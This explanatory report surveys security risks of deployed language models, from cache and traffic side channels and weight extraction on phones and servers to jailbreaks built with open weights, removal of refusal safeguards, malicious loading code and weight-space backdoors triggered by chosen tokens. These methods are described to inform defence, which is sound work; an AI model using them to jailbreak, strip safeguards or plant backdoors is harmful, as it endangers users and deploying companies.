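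Guessing is much easier when the attacker knows most of the prompt. Addagada gives the example of a bank's application that always asks for the transactions of a numbered account in a given month. Some serving software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker would have to try about 10^83 combinations to guess a block of free text, but an eight-digit account number has only 10^8 possibilities. The attacker needs only one request to check whether someone recently asked about a particular account.

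A customer can also lose the provider's protection by using an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches separate when customers connected directly. But OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, by default sent all its users' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them as one customer. One OpenRouter user's prompts then produced cache hits for another at all three providers, although at OpenAI this happened in only 4.8 percent of tests. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys. Groq and OpenAI also reported the number of cached tokens in their responses, so an attacker didn't need to measure response times.

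### Padding, batching and separate caches

Padding adds filler of random length to each packet. Cloudflare adopted it in response to the work by Weiss and colleagues, and OpenAI and Microsoft did so after McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack in 2025. Mistral and xAI also introduced fixes that year, while some other providers declined or never replied. On GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but they give no false-alarm rate for padded traffic. Padding also uses bandwidth and doesn't hide the time between packets.

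Batching sends several tokens together, which makes the text appear in jumps. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already batched tokens, probably for other reasons. A provider can also insert fake packets at random intervals. This keeps the text smooth but doubles or triples the traffic, and it reduced GPT-4o mini's score by about five points.

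A company that builds a chatbot on a provider's API can undo these measures with its own software. The provider may pad or batch the packets it sends to the company's server, but common chatbot software then unpacks them and sends the tokens to the user's browser one at a time. This is why NetEcho worked better on the chatbot built on GPT-4o than on the GPT-4o API. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the official ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots, which they found combined padding with batching.

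Separate caches for each customer stop one customer from detecting another's prompts. The serving program vLLM supports this with a "salt", a secret value that prevents identical prompts from different customers from sharing cache entries. Gu and colleagues expect the slowdown to be small because unrelated users rarely send prompts with long matching beginnings, but many applications put the same long instructions before every user's question. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured about a 45 percent increase in the median wait for the first token on a 14-billion-parameter model, and larger increases on smaller models under heavy load.

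Addagada proposes sharing the cached instructions and separating only what follows. He estimates that this would keep 93 percent of the time saved by caching when the instructions fill 2,000 of 2,119 tokens. Yan and Zhang instead keep the whole cache shared and delay replies once someone has tried many different continuations of a sensitive prompt. Their method does not delay the first few guesses, so it might not stop an attacker who needs only one request to check an account number.

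### What changes with local hosting

When a company runs a model on its own premises, traffic between the office and the model no longer crosses the internet, and no outside customer shares the cache. However, an employee who connects from home may again expose traffic to an observer on the internet.

Network administrators, and anyone who has broken into the internal network, can still record packets. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) captured 60,000 encrypted interactions with ten open models on their own server. Their classifier was 97.7 percent accurate at identifying which model had answered and 76.7 percent accurate at identifying which of six categories the prompt belonged to. The classifier was trained on examples from every model and category, and each category contained only ten prompts, so it could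 be less accurate on the more varied questions of a real office. But someone inside a company can easily collect such examples by using the same application. A company that controls its own chat software can reduce this leak by sending complete answers instead of streaming them, if its staff will accept the wait.

Colleagues who share a server may also share its cache. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) notes that the timing signal's strength depends on how much opening text the prompts share, the model's size, the load and the hardware. A quiet office server with long standard prompts could therefore produce a clear signal. If the personnel department uses a fixed template to ask about disciplinary cases, a colleague who knows the template could test employees' names one by one. Separate caches for each user or department prevent this. The server's administrators have more direct options, including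 reading prompts or weights from its memory.

A vendor's on-premise product may also send usage data or error reports back to the vendor. Encryption protects this data in transit, but the vendor can read all of it, including any prompts the software logs. A buyer can look for these connections in its firewall records and block any the product doesn't need.

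## Audits of models shipped to customers' devices and servers

A vendor can encrypt the weights it ships, but the customer's machine must decrypt them to run the model, so a customer who controls the machine may be able to copy them from its memory. A customer who can't reach the weights can still test the model offline, without query limits or logs.

### Models in Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) scanned 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of those, 602 (41 percent) did not encrypt their models, so an attacker could get the models by downloading and unpacking the apps. Encryption was rarest on Google Play, where 26 percent of the apps with models used it.

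The team then tried to recover encrypted models with a common tool for changing how a running app behaves. They used it to detect when an app was about to free a large block of memory, because by then the app had usually loaded and decrypted the whole model. This simple method captured 12 of the 15 models that the paper describes individually.

The team chose 82 apps for this test but got the machine-learning feature to run in only 29, partly because many Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. It recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62 percent, although the paper reports 66 percent. The rate may not hold for encrypted apps in general, because the sample was small and the team had picked the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models.

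The same 18 models, with the same protection, appeared in 347 apps. Many developers license a model from a specialist company instead of training one. For example, 81 apps contained the same encrypted model for checking that a live person is in front of the camera. An attacker who extracts that model from any one of them can use it to prepare attacks on the other 80.

One loan app encrypted each model and then the archive containing them, but the team still found the decrypted models in memory. Stealing a licence could be even easier than stealing a model, because developers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app. The team found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence. One supplier, Face++, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for offline use.

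### Later audits

There is little evidence that practice has improved. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a watermark for shipped models, and *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting language models on phones, both state that most on-device models are unprotected, but they cite earlier studies for this.

Newer extraction tools provide indirect evidence of how well apps protect their models. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling models, reports that the DeMistify tool extracted models from mobile apps and ran 82.73 percent of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of on-device AI security by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, reports that the THEMIS tool added its watermark to models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps. Adding the watermark involves extracting the model and rewriting some of its parameters, so a thief could probably have extracted most of those models too. Neither figure shows how many apps now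 encrypt their models, but encryption evidently doesn't stop these tools very often.

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) audited models that Apple builds into its operating systems. The team collected 1,137 model files and bundles, many of them copies of the same model for different devices, and found readable parameters in 368. The others were not necessarily encrypted, because the team's software couldn't interpret many of them and found no encryption in any format it recognised. The team also converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard software could run.

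This result is not comparable with the 41 percent for Android, which covered apps from many developers. Apple may also see no reason to hide a model that predicts when a phone will finish charging. The team told Apple about a crash and two leaks of internal information, but did not report the readable weights as a flaw. Apple replied that none of the three issues crossed a security boundary.

Readable models can still help an attacker. One of Apple's text-message filters classified all 20 of the team's test messages correctly, but it misclassified 13 of them after the team inserted invisible characters between the letters. The iPhone and iPad copies of this filter were identical and made the same mistakes, so a spammer could test messages on one device and know how the filter would label them on others. The team checked only the filter's labels, not where a phone would deliver the messages.

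Agyemang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could alter a model. On a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, they altered 16 bytes of one model's weights, and its answers to seven of eight test inputs changed. None of the software they examined checked the weights before using them. The main protection was that iPhones keep these files on a sealed part of the disk, where an attacker with administrator rights on a normal iPhone can read them but can't change them.

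### From one installed copy to other customers

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product, used a machine-learning model on each customer's computer to decide whether a file was malicious. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging in a copy of the product and took the program apart to see how it scored files, as they describe in *Cylance, I Kill You!*. They found a second component that could overrule the main model if a file resembled certain trusted programs, including a video game.

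Ashkenazy and Zini copied text strings from a game and added them to the end of malicious programs. The programs still worked, but Cylance's product now rated as safe all ten of the most common malicious programs that May and more than 80 percent of a larger set of 384. The same strings would work against other customers, because their installations scored files the same way. Cylance denied that this was a universal bypass, said that it affected one component of the product, and released a fix.

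An attacker can sometimes exploit a model just by querying it through the product, without taking the product apart. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a banking app with a model that chooses credit card offers. A user could try different inputs until the app made the most generous offer. In their tests on small models, about 50 queries were enough to reveal some of the rules linking inputs to answers.

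Atrey and colleagues propose putting a detector in the app. Their detector recognised this kind of probing with 89 percent accuracy in fewer than 50 queries, and it could stop a user who sends inputs through the app. But the design assumes that the attacker can't read the device's memory, and the Android tests showed that a moderately skilled owner often can. Someone who has extracted the model can query it without running the detector.

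Huang and colleagues add that many developers adapt a public model, which gives an attacker a good starting point. One attack that used the similarity between the adapted and public models succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. However, fooling a model on another person's phone also requires control over its input, and users normally decide what to photograph or record. This obstacle is smaller for antivirus software and message filters, because they examine material that strangers send.

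### File encryption and obfuscation

Encrypting the model file protects it from someone who has only the app package or a stolen disk, but not from the owner of a device that runs the model.

Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand, for example by renaming its layers, adding useless ones or turning the whole model into program code. It can stop a casual attacker who searches an app for familiar file types. But Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse an obfuscated model without understanding it. Huang and colleagues describe a more basic limit. The obfuscated model has to give the same answers as the original, so the device must carry out equivalent calculations, and an attacker can watch them.

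Other defences make a stolen file useless on its own. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives these results for four systems, as their developers measured them.

| System | Method | Reported protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMO | Disguises weights and links pairs of operations | An extraction tool recovered 53% of weights instead of 99% | 28% more memory |
| MMGuard | Ties the model to a key from one app | A stolen or altered model doesn't work | About 0.45 seconds longer to start; worked for 37 of 43 apps |
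| NNSplitter | Keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware | The rest of the model is only 10% accurate | Requires trusted hardware |
| TZ-LLM | Runs a whole language model in trusted hardware | The phone's operating system can't read the weights | First token 5–28% later; later tokens 1–5% slower |

MMGuard stops someone who copies the model into another app, but its checks run in software on the attacker's own device. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker could analyse or modify that software. NNSplitter's result applies to an attacker who uses the exposed part of the model as it is, but a later attack repaired the missing part.

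### Splitting a model

A vendor can also keep part of a model on its own servers. The device runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to the vendor, which runs the rest. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) mentions this arrangement as a way to save power. It also stops the device's owner from copying the complete model, because the later layers never reach the device.

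When the vendor keeps some of the model's layers on its own servers, the customer needs a constant network connection and loses some privacy, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct an input from intermediate results. The customer can also send chosen values directly to the vendor's layers, as Hasan and Vassilev's attack requires.

Other designs split the work within the customer's machine. Many trusted execution environments are too small or slow for a whole language model, so they handle the lighter steps and pass the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) outside. To hide a layer's weights W, the trusted part gives the GPU W + R, where R is a secret mask. For an input X, the GPU returns

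X(W + R) = XW + XR,

and the trusted part subtracts XR to get the correct result.

If every entry of R were random, calculating XR would take as much work as calculating XW, and using the GPU would save nothing. Designers therefore choose cheaper disguises. They change a few of the weights, add a mask with only a few independent directions, multiply each column by a secret number, or shuffle the columns. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that any efficient combination of these steps can be written as

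(W + S + L)DΠ,

where S contains the few changed weights, L is the mask with few directions, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them.

This disguise does little to hide the direction of each column. Suppose one column of W is (3, 4) and the disguise doubles it to (6, 8). If the vendor built its model by training a public one further, the public model may have a similar column, such as (3.1, 3.9). The cosine similarity of two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is above 0.999 for (6, 8) and (3.1, 3.9), but only about 0.03 for (3.1, 3.9) and an unrelated column such as (4, −3). The attacker can therefore match the shuffled columns to the public ones and estimate how much the disguise scaled them.

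The full attack also has to remove S and L. Many designs change part of the disguise every few rounds to prevent an attacker from learning it. Zhou and colleagues exploited these changes by comparing several versions of the same weights to isolate L. They then corrected the remaining errors by training the recovered model on a set of examples no larger than 1 percent of the original training set.

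The attack was tested on six methods of disguising a model's weights, including NNSplitter's, across ten combinations of model and task. It removed most of the benefit of hiding the weights. For each method, the copies averaged about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for an attacker with the full weights and 63 percent for one with only the public model and the same examples.

The tested models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and performed classification tasks, so the result may not hold for large models that write long answers. The attack also requires a public base model, which an attacker wouldn't have if the vendor had trained its model from scratch. Zhou and colleagues designed a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns, which reduced the copies' accuracy to the level an attacker could reach without the weights. But they tested it only against the existing attack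 and don't claim that it would resist a new one.

### Trusted execution environments on phones

When the whole model runs inside a trusted execution environment, its weights don't have to be disguised for an outside processor. *TZ-LLM* aims to stop users who "jailbreak" their phones, removing the manufacturer's restrictions to gain full control of the operating system. *FlexServe* (2026) considers an attacker who breaks into the operating system's core, or kernel, and could steal the user's chat history as well as the weights. In both cases, the hardware has to protect the model from an operating system that the attacker controls.

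Few app developers can easily use this protection. Huang and colleagues report that phones lack widely adopted software for running different types of model inside trusted hardware. When Sun and colleagues contacted the companies behind the apps in 2020, one said it was waiting for hardware support to encrypt its models securely. More than half of the apps with models in that study used the GPU, which programs inside a phone's trusted environment could not easily access.

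Physical attacks require more effort. Isakov and colleagues describe an attacker who connects probes to a device's circuit board and records the model as it travels from memory to the processor. Encrypting the memory hides the weights from this attacker, although the pattern of memory traffic may still reveal the architecture. Opening the chip requires a specialised laboratory, and the attacker may destroy several devices before succeeding.

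### Attackers around a server

Large models usually run on multi-GPU servers, which the vendor may not own. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers a vendor that rents machines in another company's data centre. It assumes that the vendor's software and drivers are trustworthy and that attackers may occupy three positions around them.

| Attacker's position | Route to the weights |
|---|---|
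| Another customer's virtual machine, or a server that isn't running the model | The shared management network, or spare capacity on the connection between the processor and GPU |
| Another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network | The memory of the vendor's GPU, or traffic to and from it |
| A person in the data centre | A device that records traffic between the processor and GPU, or instruments attached to the GPU |

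Each attacker gets raw bytes with no record of which layer they belong to. Jain and colleagues explain that this is rarely an obstacle, because serving software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. They cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording traffic between a processor and a GPU.

CloakLM scatters the weights across the GPU's memory, shuffles their order and limits the spare capacity that an attacker could use to copy them. The vendor's software keeps a map of where the weights are. Jain and colleagues report that models run at nearly their normal speed, and say the aim is to make theft harder, not impossible. Someone who controls the server's operating system can read the map, so CloakLM might suit a vendor that rents servers but wouldn't stop a customer that administers its own.

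Confidential computing is meant to keep customers from reading the weights of a model that runs on their hardware. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the GPU and encrypt the data that passes between them, so that administrators, other customers and anyone recording the connection can't read it. But every machine that handles the weights has to support this, and Jain and colleagues say that it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times. They believe most models run without it.

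The weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's memory, so anyone able to read the memory chips directly would get the weights. On these GPUs, the memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, so such an attack would probably require the kind of laboratory that Isakov and colleagues describe.

The main processor's memory has proved easier to attack. In 2025, several academic teams placed cheap devices between server processors and their memory modules and defeated protections from Intel and AMD. Some recovered the secret keys that the hardware uses to sign attestation evidence. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary server look like a protected one and trick a vendor into sending it the decryption key for a model. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, but a customer who runs a vendor's model on-premise has the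 physical access that the attacks require.

### On-premise versions of leading models

Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. It said NVIDIA's confidential computing would protect both the customer's prompts and Google's model.

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Guards and isolated networks protect that machine, but few other customers could offer the same security. Cohere and the French developer Mistral license models to a wider range of companies for private installation. Mistral also publishes the weights of some models, so a sealed installation would not keep those weights secret.

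The Android and Apple audits covered much smaller models on phones, so they provide little direct evidence about these server products. Google relies on confidential computing, which is a stronger approach than encrypting a file, but the company's announcement is not an independent test of it.

### How capable an attacker has to be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources they could devote to one operation.

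| Tier | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person for several days; $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One specialist for several weeks; $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten specialists for several months; $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people for a year; $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years; $1 billion |

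Sun and colleagues deliberately used a simple method on Android apps, so an attacker in the first or second tier could probably repeat it. The equipment for the 2025 attacks on server memory cost less than $1,000. Developing those attacks required specialists, but published instructions make them easier for others to copy.

RAND's lower tiers describe outsiders who start without access to the organisation that holds the weights, but the owner of a phone or an on-premise server already has the machine and can work on it undisturbed. An attacker with $10,000 might have little chance of breaking into a vendor's data centre, but could buy the vendor's product and take it apart at home.

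## Tests on downloadable models and open-source serving code

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker doesn't need to extract them from a phone or a server's memory. But the attacker may still not know exactly what a particular company runs, because companies use public models and code in different ways.

### What the attacker still has to guess

If a company runs public weights unchanged, an attacker can download an exact copy of its model, but first has to find out which model and version the company uses. This may not be difficult for an attacker who can record the company's network traffic, since Pouryousef and colleagues could usually identify a model from its encrypted packets. The weights don't reveal the rest of the application, such as the hidden instructions before each question, the input and output filters, and the documents and tools that the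 model can reach.

If a company privately fine-tunes public weights, the attacker knows the architecture and the starting parameters but has to guess how training changed them. The changes are often limited. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, the original weights stay fixed and the company trains only small additional matrices.

If a company runs public code with privately trained weights, an attacker can study the calculations and look for bugs but doesn't have the weights. The public code is usually open-source serving software. Developers rarely publish their training code and data while keeping the weights secret. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects security, lists no notable language model of that kind.

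### What the full parameters allow

The attacks below are mostly jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. With the weights, an attacker can compute exact gradients instead of estimating them from many queries. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method, published in 2023, uses them to search for a jailbreak. The attacker picks an opening y that signals agreement, such as "Sure, here is", and looks for a prompt x that maximises

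p(y | x),

the probability that the model starts its answer that way. The gradient suggests which tokens in the prompt to replace. The attacker tries some of the replacements, keeps the best and repeats. All of this happens offline, so no provider sees the failed attempts.

The attacker can also read the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to an answer. When a chat model is about to refuse, its activations tend to move in a particular direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, 2025) used this "refusal direction" to study why a meaningless string added to a prompt sometimes works on models it wasn't designed for. The likelihood of transfer depended on three things that an attacker who sees only text can't measure: how strongly the original request activated the refusal direction, how far the string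 pushed the activations away from it, and how much the string moved them in other directions.

Someone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which cheap further training removed a model's tendency to refuse. Developers have tried to build safeguards that resist removal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two of them against methods that need no gradients, including "abliteration", which suppresses the refusal direction. The safeguards improved the models' initial safety but did not eliminate the harmful knowledge from pretraining. According to Zingg and colleagues, filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, because further training can't easily bring out knowledge that the model never acquired.

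An attacker who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model can use it to target other people, but this doesn't change the copy that a company runs. The developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company's own system is at risk if someone can replace its weights file, so the company should restrict access to that file as carefully as access to its program code.

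### From a public base model to its private versions

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured in *One Leak Away* how much a public base model helps an attacker against private versions of it. They fine-tuned eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters separately on each of five public datasets, which covered general instructions, programming and school mathematics. The resulting 40 models stood in for companies' private ones. The attacker knew the base model but could not query the fine-tuned version.

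In the team's attack, the attacker first fine-tunes the base model on other tasks and records which jailbreak prompts work on both the base model and these new versions. The attacker then trains simple classifiers to predict from the base model's activations whether a prompt will transfer. For versions of Llama 2 7B, classifiers using activations from roughly the 15th layer onward were right about 75 percent of the time or more. Finally, the attacker makes small random edits to a prompt and keeps those that the classifiers predict are more likely to transfer.

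The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the five versions of each base model. For comparison, it includes prompts in other languages, which require no knowledge of the model, and GCG with two levels of access.

| Base model | Other languages, no model | GCG on the public base | GCG on the private weights | New attack on the public base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
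| Llama 2 7B | 17.4 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.4 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.4 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.2 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 21.2 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 |

The two GCG columns most clearly show the effect of keeping fine-tuned weights secret, because the method is the same in both. Across the eight base models, secrecy cut GCG's average success rate from about 50 to 22 percent. The new attack averaged 76 percent without the private weights, so a better method more than made up for the missing access. Access to private weights can still help an attacker. AutoDAN, another attack that used them, did better than the new attack on versions of four of the eight base models and succeeded every time on versions of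 DeepSeek.

Other ways of adapting the base model made little difference. Tan and colleagues repeated the attack on models they had fine-tuned with LoRA, and it succeeded 66 to 85 percent of the time. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to improve safety, lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, changed the rate by at most six points in either direction.

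Hiding the name of the base model would help only somewhat. When the attacker prepared prompts on the wrong base model, the success rate was usually lower but often still above 60 percent. Prompts prepared on Qwen 7B even worked better on versions of DeepSeek than on versions of Qwen 7B.

A company's model might resist attacks better than these 40 did, because they were all small and fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, and most of the tests had no separate filter in front of the model. When the researchers added defences, a filter for unnatural text had no effect, and a method that disrupts harmful activations reduced the attack success rate on DeepSeek's versions only from 89 to 67 percent.

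Tan and colleagues also propose a defence. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly shuffles the units inside the base model's layers and rescales some of its weights without changing its answers. If a layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each entry separately, a shuffle P replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, and the two changes cancel. With this defence, the attack's success rate fell to between 18 and 31 percent on versions of four base models. The result needs independent confirmation. Shuffling alone shouldn't affect a text-only attack, since a shuffled model gives the same answers and ordinary training changes it in the same way. Any benefit probably comes from the rescaling, which alters how later training changes the model.

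Fine-tuning may also leave a model vulnerable to bit-flip attacks in the same places. In these attacks, someone corrupts individual bits of the model in the computer's memory while it runs. *Invisible Hands*, a 2025 study of six open models, reports that an attacker can use public data to find where corruption does the most damage, and that these places stay the same after fine-tuning. The attacker still needs a way to change the memory, which an outside user of an application wouldn't normally have.

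### Transfer to closed models

In their 2023 work on GCG, Zou and colleagues used small open models to find nonsense strings that also worked on commercial chatbots, each for many different requests. This showed that an attacker could use public weights against models whose weights were secret. Later tests of the method had more modest results. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG prompts transferred to GPT-3.5 in 15.5 percent of cases and to GPT-4 in 17 percent.

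Improved methods do better on some targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) prepared one string on the open model Vicuna-7B that succeeded 82 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low, though higher than with earlier methods. Success evidently depends on the search method as well as the strength of the target, since two studies of GPT-3.5 models obtained such different rates.

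Prompts that exploit one model's exact gradients may fit that model too closely to transfer well to other models. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions. When attacks were transferred to the open model Llama 3.1, the success rate of a method based on GCG, which uses gradients, fell from 58.6 to 5.55 percent. The rate for the paper's own method, which used a model's activations to guide the search, fell from 71.6 to 44.4 percent.

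The most recent of these targets was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) used a small open model to generate attack prompts directly and reports that they transferred effectively to GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so this result is weak evidence about the closed models on sale in late 2026, but it suggests that the 2023 method's poor results on GPT-4 understate what an attacker could do with open models.

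### Code that runs when a model loads

A downloaded model can also come with malicious code that runs on the company's machines. Some model files use Python's "pickle" format, which can run commands when a program opens the file. Other models need their own Python code because they have components that standard software doesn't support. The user allows this code to run by turning on a setting such as "trust_remote_code". The code can then do anything on the machine that the user could, including stealing passwords.

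*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined five public platforms for sharing models. The safeguards below are those the platforms documented or the team could observe in October 2025.

| Platform | Model repositories | With custom loading code | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans of uploads; warnings; support for a safer file format |
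| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | Warnings after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review contributions |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | A prompt asks whether to trust the repository |

None of the five fully isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine. Hugging Face scans for known patterns, so it could miss new malicious code, and its "verified" badges confirm an organisation's identity but not that its code is safe. The percentages count repositories, not downloads, so they understate how often companies encounter this problem if popular models need custom code. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, came with custom code.

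The team then checked the code that could run during loading for weaknesses. One tool flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 percent of its findings concerned a minor programming habit. Another flagged 4.6 percent, mostly for the more serious problem of reading data in unsafe ways. A search for known malware patterns mainly matched a file format for 3D graphics, and four specialised scanners found nothing in the relevant code. The study is therefore good evidence that many users could run unsafe code, but only weak evidence that many models are malicious. Siddiq and colleagues do cite earlier work that found malicious models, some of which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

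Users add to the risk when they misunderstand the setting. In the online discussions that the team read, some developers thought it only let the software load descriptive information. Others assumed that they could trust a model's code if they fixed the model's version. Fixing the version does prevent an attacker who later hijacks the publisher's account from silently changing what the company loads. A company can also prefer the Safetensors format, which stores the weights without executable code, and load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

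### Backdoors written into the weights

A model file that contains only numbers can still be malicious, because its weights can hold a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual token, and then gives a response that the attacker chose. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to create such models by editing weights after training. The attacker in this study can alter a model file before the victim downloads it, for example by taking over the publisher's account, but never sees the victim's system.

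The method uses gradients to find weights whose adjustment would make the chosen response more likely, changes them slightly and repeats. It worked most clearly on Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. After 300 rounds, which took less than six minutes, the model produced the word "PWNED" in response to the trigger. The method had changed fewer than 6,000 parameters, about 0.0002 percent of the total. On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered model ranked the same next token first as the original model did at every position.

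Tanveer attempted this on 18 models from 14 architecture families. Eight produced the exact short response in the main experiments, two more did so after larger changes to the weights, and one did so with different triggers. Some of the other attempts were incomplete, so a failure doesn't show that a model is resistant.

Of the six altered models that Tanveer compared with their originals, only Phi-2 met the study's limit for changes on ordinary prompts. Phi-4-mini also produced the chosen word, but a buyer would notice the change in any routine test because its average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900.

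An attacker targeting a model that can use tools would want it to output a command, such as a request to open a program, because a single word is harmless. In the main experiments, Tanveer tried to plant such requests in 12 models and got the exact text from three: GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. The experiments tested only whether the models produced the text. Whether a request has any effect depends on what the surrounding software allows the model to do, so a company can limit the damage from a backdoor it hasn't found by restricting the model's permissions.

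Detection was less successful. Tanveer built a scanner that works without the trigger or a clean copy of the model, and tested it on five backdoored and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. A buyer could use it to choose which models to study more closely, but not to approve one.

Tanveer also acknowledges that the scanner's rules were adjusted on some of the same models used to test it, that most attacks ran only once per configuration, and that eight prompts can't establish that a model behaves normally on other prompts. Comparing weights with a trusted original revealed large anomalies in the altered Phi-2, but harmless fine-tuning produced anomalies too.

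A buyer can check an unchanged public model more simply by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and comparing it with one that the original developer published through a trusted channel. This exposes a copy that someone else altered, but not a backdoor that the developer put in. Publishing the training data is of limited help in finding such a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues point out that a few poisoned documents among billions can be enough to create one, and that repeating the training is expensive and wouldn't reproduce exactly the same weights.

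### Flaws in serving software

Serving software can also have ordinary programming flaws. In 2024, the security company Wiz reported one (CVE-2024-37032) in Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models locally. When Ollama downloaded a model, it used an identifier from the model's online registry to decide where to save the file, without checking the identifier's format. A malicious registry could overwrite other files on the server by sending an identifier that pointed outside the model folder. In some installations, this let an attacker run code and take over the machine. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34.

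The danger was greatest on servers that accepted requests from the internet, where anyone could tell Ollama to download from the malicious registry because it did not require a password by default. Someone who took over a server running a private model could have copied its weights, so a vendor that keeps its weights secret still depends on the security of the open-source code it uses to serve them.

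### What openness gives the buyer

A company that runs an open-weight model can test the exact model it uses, as often as it likes and with access to its activations. A cloud API provider may change the model after the tests, or serve a model other than the one it advertises, and the customer may not notice. If the developer of an open-weight model also publishes the training data, the company can check whether the data contains questions from a public benchmark, which would make the model's score on that benchmark misleading.

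The company can also keep running a version for as long as it has the hardware. Zingg and colleagues give the example of US export controls that temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A customer that depended on them had no copy to use instead. Local hosting also keeps prompts away from an outside model provider, unless the serving software sends them elsewhere.

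The company can make repairs without the vendor. It can update open-source serving code, add filters and restrict tools on its own schedule, but correcting the model itself is much harder. According to Zingg and colleagues, quick methods such as fine-tuning often fail to remove a weakness and may only hide it, while retraining from scratch costs too much to do after each discovery. Open models also have no established way to deliver updates, so someone at the company has to watch for them. Keeping one version for years makes the model's behaviour predictable for the company, but also for anyone preparing an attack.

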